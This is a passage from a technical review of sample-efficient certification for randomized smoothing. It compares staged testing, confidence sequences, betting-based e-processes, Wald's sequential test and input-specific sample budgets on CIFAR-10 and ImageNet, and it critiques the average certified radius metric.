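| 0.25, Gaussian | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4,900 | 20.4 times |
| 0.25, consistency | 84.8% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2,950 | 33.9 times |
| 0.75, Gaussian | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 16,900 | 5.9 times |
| 0.75, consistency | 32.4% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 18,800 | 5.3 times |

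(The baseline is the standard procedure with 100,000 samples and 100 pilot samples.)

At radius 0.25, certified accuracy for the Gaussian network was 60.0% with both the staged and standard procedures. For the consistency-trained network, it was 66.0% with stages and 65.8% without. At radius 0.75, the Gaussian network had 30.2% with stages and 30.6% without, and the consistency-trained network had 46.4% with both. One image is 0.2 points, so these differences are only one or two images and could come from random noise alone. Running time fell by almost the same factors as the sample count. The standard procedure took 4.12 hours for the 500 images on one consumer graphics card. For the Gaussian network, the staged time works out to about 12 minutes at radius 0.25 and about 40 minutes at radius 0.75.

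Most of the remaining computation goes to very few inputs. For the Gaussian network at radius 0.25, the 3% of inputs that reach the last stage use 73% of all the samples. At radius 0.75, about 10% reach it and use 72%, and more than half of those end without a certificate. (The appendix that gives this split has its "abstained" and "certified" labels the wrong way round. Read as printed, it would have 100 samples certifying 48.8% of the inputs at radius 0.75, which is impossible.)

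Staged testing reduces sampling by a larger factor for the consistency-trained network than for the Gaussian one at the small radius, but by a smaller factor at the large radius. The consistency-trained network's predictions are steadier under noise, so 100 samples settle more of its inputs at the small radius, where the threshold is 0.841. At radius 0.75, its steadier predictions mean that fewer inputs can be rejected early and more can be certified, and certifying an input takes at least 10,000 further samples. A better network can therefore have a smaller reduction factor, which makes the factor a poor way to compare networks.

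Savings also depend on the list of stages. The table below compares lists for the Gaussian network. Across these lists, certified accuracy is 60.0% at radius 0.25 and 30.2% to 30.4% at radius 0.75.

| Stage sizes | Reduction at radius 0.25 | Reduction at radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000; 110,000 | 10.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 30,000; 60,000; 90,000; 120,000 | 3.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 100; 1,000; 10,000; 120,000 | 20.4 times | 5.9 times |
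| 100; 800; 6,400; 24,000; 123,000 | 24.3 times | 7.2 times |

Evenly spaced stages do badly because every input uses 30,000 samples before the first decision. Stages that grow by a large factor work much better. The list with five stages does best, probably because its 24,000-sample stage settles some inputs that would otherwise go straight to the largest stage. At radius 0.75, the 1,000-sample stage in the recommended list is nearly useless. Dropping it and using a last stage of 116,000 samples gave a 6.0-fold reduction instead of 5.9-fold.

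At small radii, some of the saving is possible without stages. In the two-stage run with 1,000 and 110,000 samples at radius 0.25, the first stage certified 62.0% of the inputs and the second another 3.2%. A flat budget of 1,000 would therefore have lost roughly 3 percentage points and used 1,100 samples per input, about 91 times fewer than the standard procedure. A user who can accept that loss doesn't need CertifyAdp at this radius. At 0.75, a flat budget of 1,000 certifies nothing, and a flat 10,000 would have lost about 6 of the roughly 30 percentage points for a tenfold saving, so stages help much more there.

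Horváth and colleagues used an ensemble of ten networks instead of one and report a 55-fold reduction in samples at radius 0.25, compared with the standard procedure with 100,000 samples.

### Radii chosen in advance and undecided inputs

CertifyAdp needs the radius before it starts, because each stage compares its bounds with the threshold for that radius. An input that passes at 0.25 after 100 samples may have a true radius of 0.3 or 1.0, and the procedure stops without determining which. The bound at the stopping stage is still valid, since all the lower bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. If all 100 samples agree, the user can report a radius of 0.35 instead of 0.25. But an average certified radius (ACR) computed from such early stops would mostly reflect the stopping rule, so CertifyAdp cannot replace the standard procedure for measuring ACR. A curve of certified accuracy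 at several radii requires either a separate run for each radius or one run that continues until it has decided every radius, and both options reduce the saving in samples.

The savings are also averages. Someone who needs an answer within a fixed time for every input has to plan for 131,200 samples, which is more than the standard procedure uses.

Discarding the counts between stages also wastes some samples. The Bonferroni correction doesn't require independent tests, so the last stage could reuse the 11,100 samples from the earlier stages and draw only 108,900 new ones, about 9% fewer than it draws now, with the same guarantee.

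An input still undecided after the last stage gets no certificate. Voráček objects that inputs needing more than n_s samples therefore cannot be certified, and that splitting α equally weakens the small stages, where most inputs finish. Voráček's tests, which allow a decision after any number of samples, needed fewer samples on average than CertifyAdp in every comparison in that paper.

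## Tests that can stop after any sample

CertifyAdp can stop at only four points, all fixed before it starts. Voráček removes this restriction with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p_A after each sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value, so a researcher can check the interval after every sample and decide whether to stop while keeping the chance of a false certificate within α. To test a radius r, the researcher samples until the whole interval lies above the threshold Φ(r/σ), which certifies the input, or below it, which ends the attempt. On CIFAR-10, Voráček's better version used 1.2 to 3.7 times fewer samples than CertifyAdp.

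Since all the intervals hold simultaneously, the researcher can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound so far, and the interval never widens. The Clopper–Pearson bound can't be used this way directly, because it is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Voráček gives two constructions that work without a fixed sample size, one based on ordinary intervals and one based on betting.

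### Dividing α among endless checks

The union-bound construction computes an ordinary interval at each of a series of sample counts and gives each interval a small share of α as its allowed failure probability. CertifyAdp can give each of its four stages an equal share, but an endless sequence of checks needs shares that shrink fast enough to add up to α. Voráček checks after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, and gives the check at 2^k samples the share α/(k(k+1)).

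These shares add up to α because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). The sum is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) and so on, and everything cancels except the 1. The check at 2 samples gets α/2, the one at 1,024 gets α/110, and the one at 131,072 still gets α/306.

Between checks, the test keeps using the last interval. That interval is based on more than half of the samples drawn so far, so it is at most about 1.4 times as wide as a new interval computed with the same share of the allowed error probability.

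Checking after every sample would give wider intervals than the doubling schedule. The shares α/(t(t+1)) also add up to α, but the share for the 100,000th sample would be only one ten-billionth of α. The width of an interval after t samples is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/share)/t). With α = 0.001, ln(1/share) at that sample would be about 30, compared with about 12.6 for the doubling schedule, so the interval would be about 1.5 times as wide.

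With doubling, the check at t samples is number k = log₂ t, and its share is about α/k². The logarithm of 1/share is therefore about ln(1/α) + 2·ln(log₂ t), and the width shrinks in proportion to

√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t),

ignoring constant factors. The log log t term is the price of being able to stop at any time, and it grows extremely slowly. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 samples, 2·ln(log₂ t) rises only from 4.6 to 6.0.

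No confidence sequence can avoid the ln ln t term. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of t samples keeps straying from the true mean p by about √(2p(1−p)(ln ln t)/t). A confidence sequence whose width shrank faster than this would eventually exclude the true mean.

In the experiments, Voráček ran a check each time the sample count had grown by 10% and gave the k-th check the share 5α/((k+4)(k+5)). These shares also add up to α. The checks used randomized Clopper–Pearson intervals. Closely spaced checks do better in long runs and widely spaced ones in short runs, but the results varied little with the spacing.

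### Betting against the threshold

The betting construction doesn't divide α. Suppose σ = 1 and the radius to test is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.691. A gambler bets on whether the classifier will return the chosen class on the next noise sample, at odds that would be fair if p_A were equal to p. A bet that it will pays 1/p times the stake, and a bet that it won't pays 1/(1 − p) times.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and before each sample stakes a fraction q̂ of it on agreement and the rest on disagreement. An agreeing sample multiplies the wealth by q̂/p and a disagreeing one by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). If p_A really equals p, the average multiplier is

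p · q̂/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever q̂ is. The gambler can't expect to gain, so if the wealth becomes very large, p is probably not the true value.

By Ville's inequality, a quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 0.001, the gambler can rule out p once their wealth reaches 1,000. The bound holds over all times at once, so the gambler can check after every sample without raising the chance of error above α. Statisticians call a quantity that supports this kind of test an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, defines it as a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 no matter when one chooses to stop.

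The remaining question is how much to stake. Staking everything on the likelier outcome would maximise the average wealth, but the first contrary sample would then ruin the gambler. The Kelly criterion maximises the average logarithm of the wealth instead, and it sets q̂ equal to the true p_A. Since p_A is unknown, the gambler has to estimate it from the samples so far. The plain share of agreements won't do, because it is 1 or 0 after the first sample and would again put everything on one outcome. Voráček uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate,

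q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1),

where H is the number of agreements among the t samples so far. This gives 0.5 before the first sample, 0.75 after one agreement and 0.83 after two.

Suppose every sample agrees. The first bet reduces the gambler's wealth to 0.5/0.691, or 0.72. The next two bets multiply it by 1.08 and 1.21, and the fourth brings it to 1.20. The wealth passes 1,000 at the 25th sample, which certifies the input at radius 0.5. A test planned for a fixed number of samples would need 19 agreeing samples, so being able to stop at any time requires six more.

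To get a full interval instead of a test at one threshold, the gambler would have to play a separate game for every p between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the wealth in each game is

ln W(p) = Σ [x · ln q̂ + (1 − x) · ln(1 − q̂)] − H · ln p − (t − H) · ln(1 − p).

The sum runs over the samples, x is 1 for an agreement and 0 otherwise, and q̂ is the estimate just before each sample. The bets don't depend on p, so all the games can share one running sum. The rest of the formula is a convex function of p, so the values of p that the gambler has not ruled out form a single interval, and a binary search finds each end.

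Testing a fixed radius is even simpler because the wealth depends only on H and t, not on the order of the samples. A table computed in advance can therefore list the smallest H that rules out the threshold at each t. This minimum never falls as t grows, and each wealth value can be computed from a neighbouring one in a single step, so building the table for N samples takes at most 2N steps. The same table works for every test input with that threshold, and each check only compares H with a table entry.

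### Where the advantage over CertifyAdp comes from

With only four stages, splitting α equally weakens the small stages only slightly, so Voráček's objection to it matters little here. At a threshold of 0.691, a test planned for exactly 100 samples certifies an input if 84 of them agree. CertifyAdp needs 85 at its 100-sample stage, and the betting test is the strictest at that point, needing 88.

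The advantage comes from having more places to stop. Take an input with p_A = 0.8. CertifyAdp certifies it after 100 samples about 13% of the time and otherwise draws 1,000 fresh ones, for an average of about 970. The betting test keeps its earlier samples and stops after roughly 320. (Neither figure includes pilot samples.)

### The lowest possible cost

No test with the same error probabilities uses fewer samples on average than Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, so it shows how much other tests could still improve. It assumes that the researcher already knows the true p_A, call it q, and only has to prove that it isn't the threshold p. The test multiplies the factors q/p for each agreement and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for each disagreement, and stops when the product reaches 1/α. In the betting game, the test corresponds to a gambler who knows the right stake from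 the start.

Each sample changes the logarithm of the product by an average of

D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity, D, is the relative entropy between q and p, which measures how easily the two can be told apart from samples. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so the test needs about ln(1/α)/D samples on average. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the same growth rate for betting tests in general.

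The threshold here is 0.691, and α is 0.001, so ln(1/α) is 6.91. If p_A is 0.9, D is 0.1246 and the test needs about 55 samples. If p_A is 0.70, D is 0.00017 and the test needs about 40,000 samples. The table gives more examples, with an allowed error probability of 0.001 in both directions.

| True p_A | True radius (σ = 1) | Average samples, Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 19 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 55 |
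| 0.8 | 0.84 | 230 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 40,000 |
| 0.692 | 0.502 | 10 million |
| 0.68 | 0.47 | 23,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 87 |
| 0.15 | none | 11 |

Near the threshold p, the number of samples needed is about 2p(1 − p)·ln(1/α) divided by the square of the gap between p_A and p, so halving the gap quadruples it. Certifying the "cat" input from the standard procedure (p_A = 0.8, σ = 0.5) at a radius of 0.42 would take about 11 million samples even with Wald's test.

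In practice, p_A is unknown, and estimating it takes extra samples. With the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, the logarithm of the wealth after t samples is lower than in Wald's test by about half the logarithm of t. The number of samples needed rises from 55 to roughly 70 at p_A = 0.9, and from 40,000 to roughly 70,000 at 0.70.

Inputs close to the threshold therefore need many samples under any test, and they can dominate the average sample count. If the p_A values of a test set were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a researcher ran Wald's test with a cap of 100,000 samples per input, about 1% of the inputs would hit the cap and use half of all the samples. Raising the cap to a million would roughly triple the average, mostly because of inputs whose true radius differs from r by less than 0.02.

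Large radii require many samples for a different reason, which is that the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. At r = 3σ, even an input on which every run agrees needs at least 5,114 samples. The betting test needs about 8,900 agreeing samples, and CertifyAdp needs at least 11,100, not counting its pilot batch. Stopping at any time therefore saves only about a fifth of the samples for the easiest inputs at this radius.

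### One run for several radii and classes

A confidence sequence has no last stage, so in practice a researcher has to cap the number of samples and abstain on inputs that reach the cap. The researcher can later raise the cap and continue from the existing samples without weakening the guarantee, which CertifyAdp does not allow. One run can also test several radii, because every interval in the sequence is valid for all of them at once. The same run could continue until the interval is narrow enough to report a radius.

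Some borderline inputs need many samples only because the usual formula replaces p_B, the runner-up's probability, with 1 − p_A. Voráček suggests running one confidence sequence for the top class and another for the class with the second-highest count. That class may not be the true runner-up, but its count, and therefore its upper bound, is at least as high as the true runner-up's, so the certificate stays sound.

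An input with p_A = 0.70 and every other class at or below 0.1 has a radius of 0.90σ by the full formula, instead of 0.52σ. With σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 is therefore no longer close to the limit. Certifying it only requires showing that p_A is above 0.6 and p_B is below 0.2, which takes a few hundred samples instead of 40,000.

Voráček measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 with ordinary fixed-budget bounds. The average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61, and how α was divided between the two bounds made no significant difference. This gain is larger than I would expect from Cohen and colleagues' remark that one runner-up usually has most of the remaining probability.

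### The measured saving

Voráček compared both sequences with CertifyAdp on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-40-2 (a small residual network) trained on noisy images with σ = 1. CertifyAdp used its four recommended stages. To see how much the result depended on the network, Voráček trained a second one the same way and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an input is certifiable at the given radius.

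| Network and radius | CertifyAdp | Union-bound sequence | Betting sequence | Reduction, betting against CertifyAdp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.5 | 1,976 ± 41 | 635 ± 157 | 531 ± 157 | 3.7 times |
| Original, 1.25 | 3,593 ± 574 | 2,557 ± 234 | 2,169 ± 257 | 1.7 times |
| Original, 2 | 4,623 ± 47 | 2,670 ± 271 | 2,130 ± 339 | 2.2 times |
| Retrained, 0.5 | 4,150 ± 523 | 2,665 ± 78 | 2,206 ± 150 | 1.9 times |
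| Retrained, 1.25 | 2,266 ± 640 | 1,674 ± 37 | 1,665 ± 84 | 1.4 times |
| Retrained, 2 | 4,760 ± 131 | 3,717 ± 361 | 3,932 ± 199 | 1.2 times |

On average, the betting sequence uses 25 to 190 times fewer samples than the standard procedure's 100,000. CertifyAdp, which samples in stages, uses 21 to 51 times fewer, so sampling in stages already achieves most of the saving.

The factor of 3.7 at radius 0.5 is the best case and shrinks to 1.9 for the retrained network. Both methods used far more samples on that network at this radius, although the training recipe was identical. A few borderline images could explain this, since in a test set of 500 images, one image that reaches CertifyAdp's last stage adds 262 samples to the average. I therefore trust the direction of these results more than any single factor.

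The betting sequence also needed fewer samples than CertifyAdp in all six comparisons where Voráček used uniform noise and measured a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. The average fell from 423 to 138 samples at radius 0.5, but only from 3,520 to 2,680 at radius 1 and from 3,823 to 3,007 at radius 1.5. With a retrained network, it fell by factors of 2.3, 1.2 and 1.5 at the same radii.

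The betting sequence needed fewer samples than the union-bound sequence in ten of the twelve comparisons. In theory it is weaker in long runs, because the bound on its width contains log t instead of log log t. The two exceptions, both at the largest radius with a retrained network, had some of the highest sample counts, which fits the theory, but the differences were smaller than the spread.

Voráček doesn't compare certified accuracy curves, on the grounds that an adaptive test spends no samples on improving the certificate beyond the chosen radius.

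### Why the time falls less than the sample count

At radius 0.5 on the original network, the betting sequence cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.7 but the time per image by a factor of only 2.6, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. At radius 2, it cut the samples by a factor of 2.2 and the time by a factor of 1.8, from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds. For the other kind of perturbation, a 15% reduction in samples with the retrained network at radius 1 saved no time (0.31 seconds against 0.30).

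Graphics processors run many inputs in parallel, so a batch of 100 noisy copies takes little longer than a batch of 25. A test that could stop after 25 samples saves almost no time if the processor has already started on 100 copies of the same image. CertifyAdp avoids this problem because its stage sizes are all multiples of 100, so they fill whole batches.

Voráček also used batches of 100 but, for the confidence sequences, filled them with copies of different images. Each batch takes the undecided images with the fewest samples so far, and once the test decides an image, others take its place. Checking only between batches preserves the guarantee, because checking less often can't raise the chance of a false certificate.

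Mixed batches keep the processor busy, and they explain how the average can be as low as 138 samples with batches of 100. But they need a supply of waiting images, which a test set provides. If a camera sends one frame at a time, most of each batch would go to that single frame. Sorting images into batches and keeping separate counts probably also takes time, since Voráček's method took 20% to 40% longer per sample than CertifyAdp in the main experiment.

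### Learning the first bets

Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, try to reduce the number of samples needed to learn p_A during the test. They train a small additional model to predict a starting guess, or prior, for each image, and use it in an e-process. They claim a 20-fold reduction in samples compared with "traditional methods", with similar certification performance and the same kind of guarantee. They also propose using more samples on inputs where an application's risk is higher, which is possible because the test can stop or continue at any point.

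The approach is sound in principle. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate amounts to using the same prior for every image, and a better prior would improve the early bets. A bad prior would waste samples but not produce more false certificates, because each bet is fair for any stake chosen before its sample is drawn. The prior must not depend on the noise samples that the test counts.

For a decision at one radius, however, even a perfect prior can't beat Wald's test. At a threshold of 0.691, it would save at most about 15 of the 70 samples that Voráček's betting test uses at p_A = 0.9, and about 30,000 of the 70,000 at p_A = 0.70. The factor of 20 that Cullen and colleagues claim therefore can't be a gain over the betting test on this task. It is also no larger than the reductions that Voráček's averages already imply against 100,000 samples, although Cullen and colleagues may be measuring a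 harder task than deciding a single radius.

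## Choosing the number of samples for each input

The early-stopping tests check whether a radius chosen in advance holds, but computing the average certified radius (ACR) requires a radius for every input. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Ruoxin Chen and colleagues compute these radii but vary the number of samples for each input. They roughly estimate p_A from a small pilot batch, then use a table to find the smallest number of samples that keeps the loss of radius within a limit set by the user. On ImageNet at σ = 1, this cut the average number of samples from 100,000 to about 26,000 and lowered ACR by roughly 0.02.

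### Limiting the lost radius

Chen and colleagues start from a reference budget, for example 100,000 samples. For an input with top-class probability p_A, the absolute decline at a smaller budget n is

σ·Φ⁻¹(L(p_A, 100,000)) − σ·Φ⁻¹(L(p_A, n)),

where L(p, n) is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound after p·n successes in n samples. This is the radius at the reference budget minus the radius at the smaller one, assuming that the share of agreeing samples equals p_A both times. The relative decline is the same difference divided by the radius at the reference budget. An input whose radius falls from 2.00 to 1.95 has an absolute decline of 0.05 and a relative decline of 2.5%.

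If p_A were known, a simple search would find the smallest n that respects the limit. Since it isn't, the procedure works with an interval:

1. Before certifying anything, compute the smallest sufficient n for each p on a fine grid from 0 to 1. If the limit allows the whole radius to be lost, enter 0.
2. For each input, draw the pilot samples, pick the most common class, and compute a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for p_A, with failure probability α/2 at each end.
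3. Look up the budgets for both ends of the interval and take the larger.
4. Bring the number of samples up to this budget, compute the usual lower bound on p_A, and return the class with its radius, or abstain if the bound is below one half.

The table depends on σ, α, the reference budget and the limit, but not on the network or the images, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every test set.

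Chen and colleagues prove that the chosen budget keeps the absolute decline within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, because the pilot interval contains p_A with at least that probability. They also prove that no smaller budget suffices, because with any smaller one the decline would exceed the limit for some value of p_A in the interval.

Checking only the ends of the pilot interval is enough for the absolute limit, because the required budget never falls as p_A rises. For the relative limit, it can give too few samples. An input with p_A = 0.51 needs about 90,000 samples to keep 95% of its tiny radius. If its pilot interval runs from 0.45 to 0.57, however, the lower end requires no samples and the upper end requires far fewer than 90,000.

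### Which inputs get many samples

The table below gives the required budgets for a few values of p_A, with an absolute limit of 0.05 and a relative limit of 5%.

| p_A | Radius at 100,000 samples | Budget, absolute limit 0.05 | Budget, relative limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 0 | 75,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 4,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 6,300 | 4,400 |
| 0.99 | 2.29 | 18,000 | 5,700 |
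| 0.999 | 3.00 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 82,000 | 47,000 |

(Calculated for σ = 1, a reference budget of 100,000 and α = 0.001, and rounded.)

Under the absolute limit, the inputs that the network classifies most reliably use the most samples, because taking fewer samples reduces their certified radius the most. When testing a fixed radius, these inputs instead need the fewest samples. The betting test certifies an input at radius 0.5 after 25 agreeing samples, but measuring its radius to within 0.05 of the reference takes 82,000 samples.

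The relative limit gives large sample budgets to inputs with very small radii as well as those with very large radii, because it lets a tiny radius shrink by only a tiny amount. Most of those samples go to radii too small to be useful, which is a good reason to prefer the absolute limit.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the gain with two inputs, one with p_A = 0.51 and one with p_A = 0.99. A flat budget gives each input 50,000 samples. Their method keeps the same total but gives 35,000 to the first and 65,000 to the second. The first input's radius falls by about 0.002 and the second's rises by about 0.003, so the average rises by 0.0005. The gain is very small here because both budgets are large.

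In practice, the budgets are larger than those in the table because the procedure has to allow for the upper end of the pilot interval. If 95 of 100 pilot samples agree, the interval reaches about 0.994, which requires 21,000 samples, although an input with p_A = 0.95 needs only 8,500. If all 100 agree, the interval reaches 1 and the input gets 82,000 samples. An input with p_A = 0.99 gets this budget more than a third of the time. A pilot batch of 1,000 with 950 agreeing samples would reduce the budget from 21,000 to about 11,000.

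### The measured saving

Chen and colleagues certified ImageNet images with a network trained for consistency, on one consumer graphics card. The standard procedure took 962 minutes. At σ = 1 and a reference budget of 100,000 samples, the table compares their method with flat budgets close to its average.

| Budget | Average samples | Minutes | ACR | Largest loss of radius | Certified at 0 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 | At 3.5 |
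|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific, limit 0.05 | 25,987 | 250 | 0.958 | 0.05 | 40.6% | 31.8% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Flat | 26,000 | 250 | 0.917 | 0.35 | 41.0% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Input-specific, limit 0.10 | 19,209 | 185 | 0.943 | 0.10 | 40.2% | 31.8% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Flat | 19,400 | 186 | 0.903 | 0.43 | 41.0% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 16.2% | 0% |

With the loss in certified radius limited to 0.05 per image, the method is 3.8 times as fast as the standard procedure. About 41% of the images get a certificate for the right class, so this loss lowers ACR by at most about 0.02. The ACR at the full budget is therefore near 0.98, and Sun and colleagues report 0.982 for a network trained by the same method.

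Nearly all of the advantage over the flat budget comes from the largest radii. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The flat budget of 26,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.46, so its curve ends there. The curve for the adaptive budgets continues to 3.76, and 13.4% of the images still have a certificate at 3.5. This stretch adds at most 0.04 to the area, out of a total gain of 0.041. The largest loss under the flat budget is 0.35, the drop in the maximum certifiable radius from 3.81 to 3.46.

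At small radii, the adaptive budgets certify slightly fewer images, by 0.4 percentage points at radius 0 and 0.8 points at radius 1.0. For an input with p_A = 0.84, whose radius is close to 1.0, the flat budget uses 26,000 samples and the adaptive method often uses less than half as many.

The saving is smaller at σ = 0.5, where a limit of 0.05 needed an average of 32,992 samples per input and took 317 minutes. ACR was 0.794, compared with 0.770 when every input got 33,000 samples. The limit is a larger fraction of σ, which reduces the samples each input needs, but the network's predictions are more stable under the weaker noise, so more inputs have a p_A close to 1 and need more samples.

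A researcher can also use the savings to certify larger radii. With a reference budget of 500,000 at σ = 1, the method averaged 104,037 samples per image and raised ACR to 1.015. It took 999 minutes, only slightly longer than the standard procedure. At σ = 0.5, the same reference budget averaged 144,220 samples per image and certified 29.8% of the images at radius 2.0. Using 144,400 samples for every image certified none at that radius, because the largest radius that many samples can certify at this σ is 1.95.

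Chen and colleagues write in the text of their paper that at σ = 1, their method with a reference budget of 200,000 samples has a higher ACR than a flat 200,000 per input and takes 0.56 times as long. This looks like a slip, because neither scheme gives any input more than 200,000 samples, so the adaptive one can have a higher ACR only by chance. Both figures make sense if the comparison was with a flat 100,000.

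The speedups were larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, probably because fewer CIFAR-10 images need the large budgets. At σ = 1 and radius 2.5, Sun and colleagues certified 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 21.0% of ImageNet images with consistency-trained networks. The speedup depends on how p_A is distributed over the test set, so it is smaller for a steadier network.

### False certificates and missed limits

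For a given input, the certificate can be false, which breaks soundness, or the radius can fall short of the reference by more than the limit, which does not affect soundness.

If the procedure computed its bound only from fresh samples, the certificates would be sound for any budget in the table, because the budget would be fixed before counting began. A misleading pilot batch would only make the radius smaller than expected.

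The published algorithm instead draws only the difference between the chosen budget and the pilot size, then counts agreement over all the samples, including the pilot ones. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a sample size that does not depend on the outcomes. Here the pilot outcomes determine the sample size and are also counted, so the bound's guarantee no longer applies directly, and neither proposition shows that it still holds.

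Reusing the pilot samples probably does no harm under the absolute limit. If the pilot batch shows more agreement than p_A, the budget is large and the excess has little effect on the bound. If it shows less, the budget is small and the shortfall keeps the bound low. Both effects make a false certificate less likely. The relative limit is riskier because its budgets shrink as p_A rises from just above one half to about 0.9. A pilot batch with too much agreement is then followed by fewer samples to correct it, and the failure probability can exceed α.

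Leaving the pilot samples out of the final count solves this problem. With 100 pilot samples per input, it adds only 0.4% to the average of 26,000 samples and makes the certificate's proof straightforward.

The limit on lost radius applies to a radius calculated as if the observed share equalled p_A, but the observed share varies between runs. For an input with p_A = 0.999 at σ = 1, the certified radii from two runs of the standard procedure, each with the full 100,000 samples, typically differ by about 0.03. A limit of 0.05 therefore describes the typical loss, and a particular run can lose more.

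### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Voráček calls the limit a heuristic for this reason and proposes a confidence sequence instead. This method samples until the interval for p_A is narrow enough, then reports the radius computed from the interval's lower end. Because all the intervals hold at once, the final width guarantees how precisely p_A itself is known. Voráček adds that a 1995 algorithm by Dagum and colleagues could also make the original two-phase scheme rigorous.

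Voráček ran both kinds of confidence sequence on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1, sampling each image until the 99.9% confidence interval was narrower than a chosen width. The baseline was the staged method of Horváth and colleagues. The table gives the average number of samples per image.

| Width of the interval for p_A | Betting sequence | Union-bound sequence | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20,918 | 21,513 | 81,080 |
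| 0.02 | 47,215 | 49,198 | 94,900 |
| 0.01 | 199,771 | 197,628 | 768,560 |

The sequences needed two to four times fewer samples than the staged method. An interval width of 0.01 takes twice the standard sample budget, so the sequences save samples relative to that budget only if a wider interval is acceptable.

These widths are in probability, and the same width in probability can correspond to very different ranges of radius. With σ = 1, an interval from 0.69 to 0.70 puts the radius between 0.50 and 0.52, while an equally wide interval from 0.989 to 0.999 puts it between 2.29 and 3.09. Stopping at a fixed width therefore wastes samples on inputs with moderate probabilities and stops too early on inputs with probabilities near 1, where stopping early can lower the ACR most.

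A rule closer to the aim of Chen and colleagues would stop when the radii at the two ends of the interval differ by at most 0.05. The rule would also need a cap on the radius, because if every sample agrees, the upper end of the interval stays at 1, where the radius is infinite, and sampling would never stop.

Such a rule would also need far more samples. For an input with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 1, even an ordinary 99.9% interval becomes narrow enough only after about 240,000 samples, and a confidence sequence needs more. The table in Chen and colleagues' paper gives 18,000 at the same p_A. Their limit is relative to a larger budget and accepts that budget's error, whereas the interval has to estimate the true radius precisely. Voráček did not run input-specific sampling in this experiment, so the figures don't show which method would do better on equal terms.

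### The inputs that ACR rewards

The ImageNet gain went almost entirely to images with p_A close to 1. According to Sun and colleagues, average certified radius (ACR) favours such inputs by construction. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the certified radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An increase that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing. At the standard sampling budget, a small increase in p_A near 1 can add more than 1,000 times as much to ACR as the same increase on a hard input. Sun and colleagues also prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any ACR if the budget is large enough.

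They then checked whether this affects the networks that researchers build. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, a network trained with plain Gaussian noise has an ACR of 0.534 and certifies 51.5% of the images at radius 0. CAT-RS, the published training method with the highest ACR in their comparison, reaches 0.815 but certifies only 43.2% at radius 0. It certifies more images than plain training from radius 0.5 upwards.

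As a further test, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. It discards images with a low p_A after a warm-up period, trains more often on images with large radii, and searches for noise that still fools the network on those images. The resulting network had an ACR of 0.844, higher than that of any published method they tested, and certified 42.0% of the images at radius 0. They acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. They object to calling a method the best when only its ACR is higher, and they found seven papers from 2020 to 2024 that did so.

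Their survey also lists the paper by Chen and colleagues among those that report a better ACR without a better certified accuracy at every radius. The figures above show this, but the criticism applies only partly to input-specific sampling. Changing the number of samples does not change the classifier, so each image's p_A stays the same. A higher ACR then means that sampling has certified more of the radius the classifier already had.

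Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how p_A is distributed over the test set, estimated with a large budget such as 100,000 samples. Adaptive and flat budgets should give the same result on this measure because the network is the same in both cases.

The choice depends on which radii a user needs. For a threat of size 1.0, using 26,000 samples for every image certified more ImageNet images than adaptive sample counts did, and the extra radius beyond 3.46 doesn't help. A test at radius 1.0 alone would need fewer samples than either. Input-specific sampling makes sense for someone who wants the whole curve up to the largest radii, or who has to report ACR because earlier papers did.

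In that last case, ACR can be compared with published values from the standard procedure only if the loss limit is much tighter than 0.05. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the five published training methods that improve on plain Gaussian noise have ACRs between 0.529 and 0.562. About three quarters of the images get a certificate, so a limit of 0.05 could lower ACR by up to 0.038, which is more than the 0.033 gap between the best and worst of these methods.

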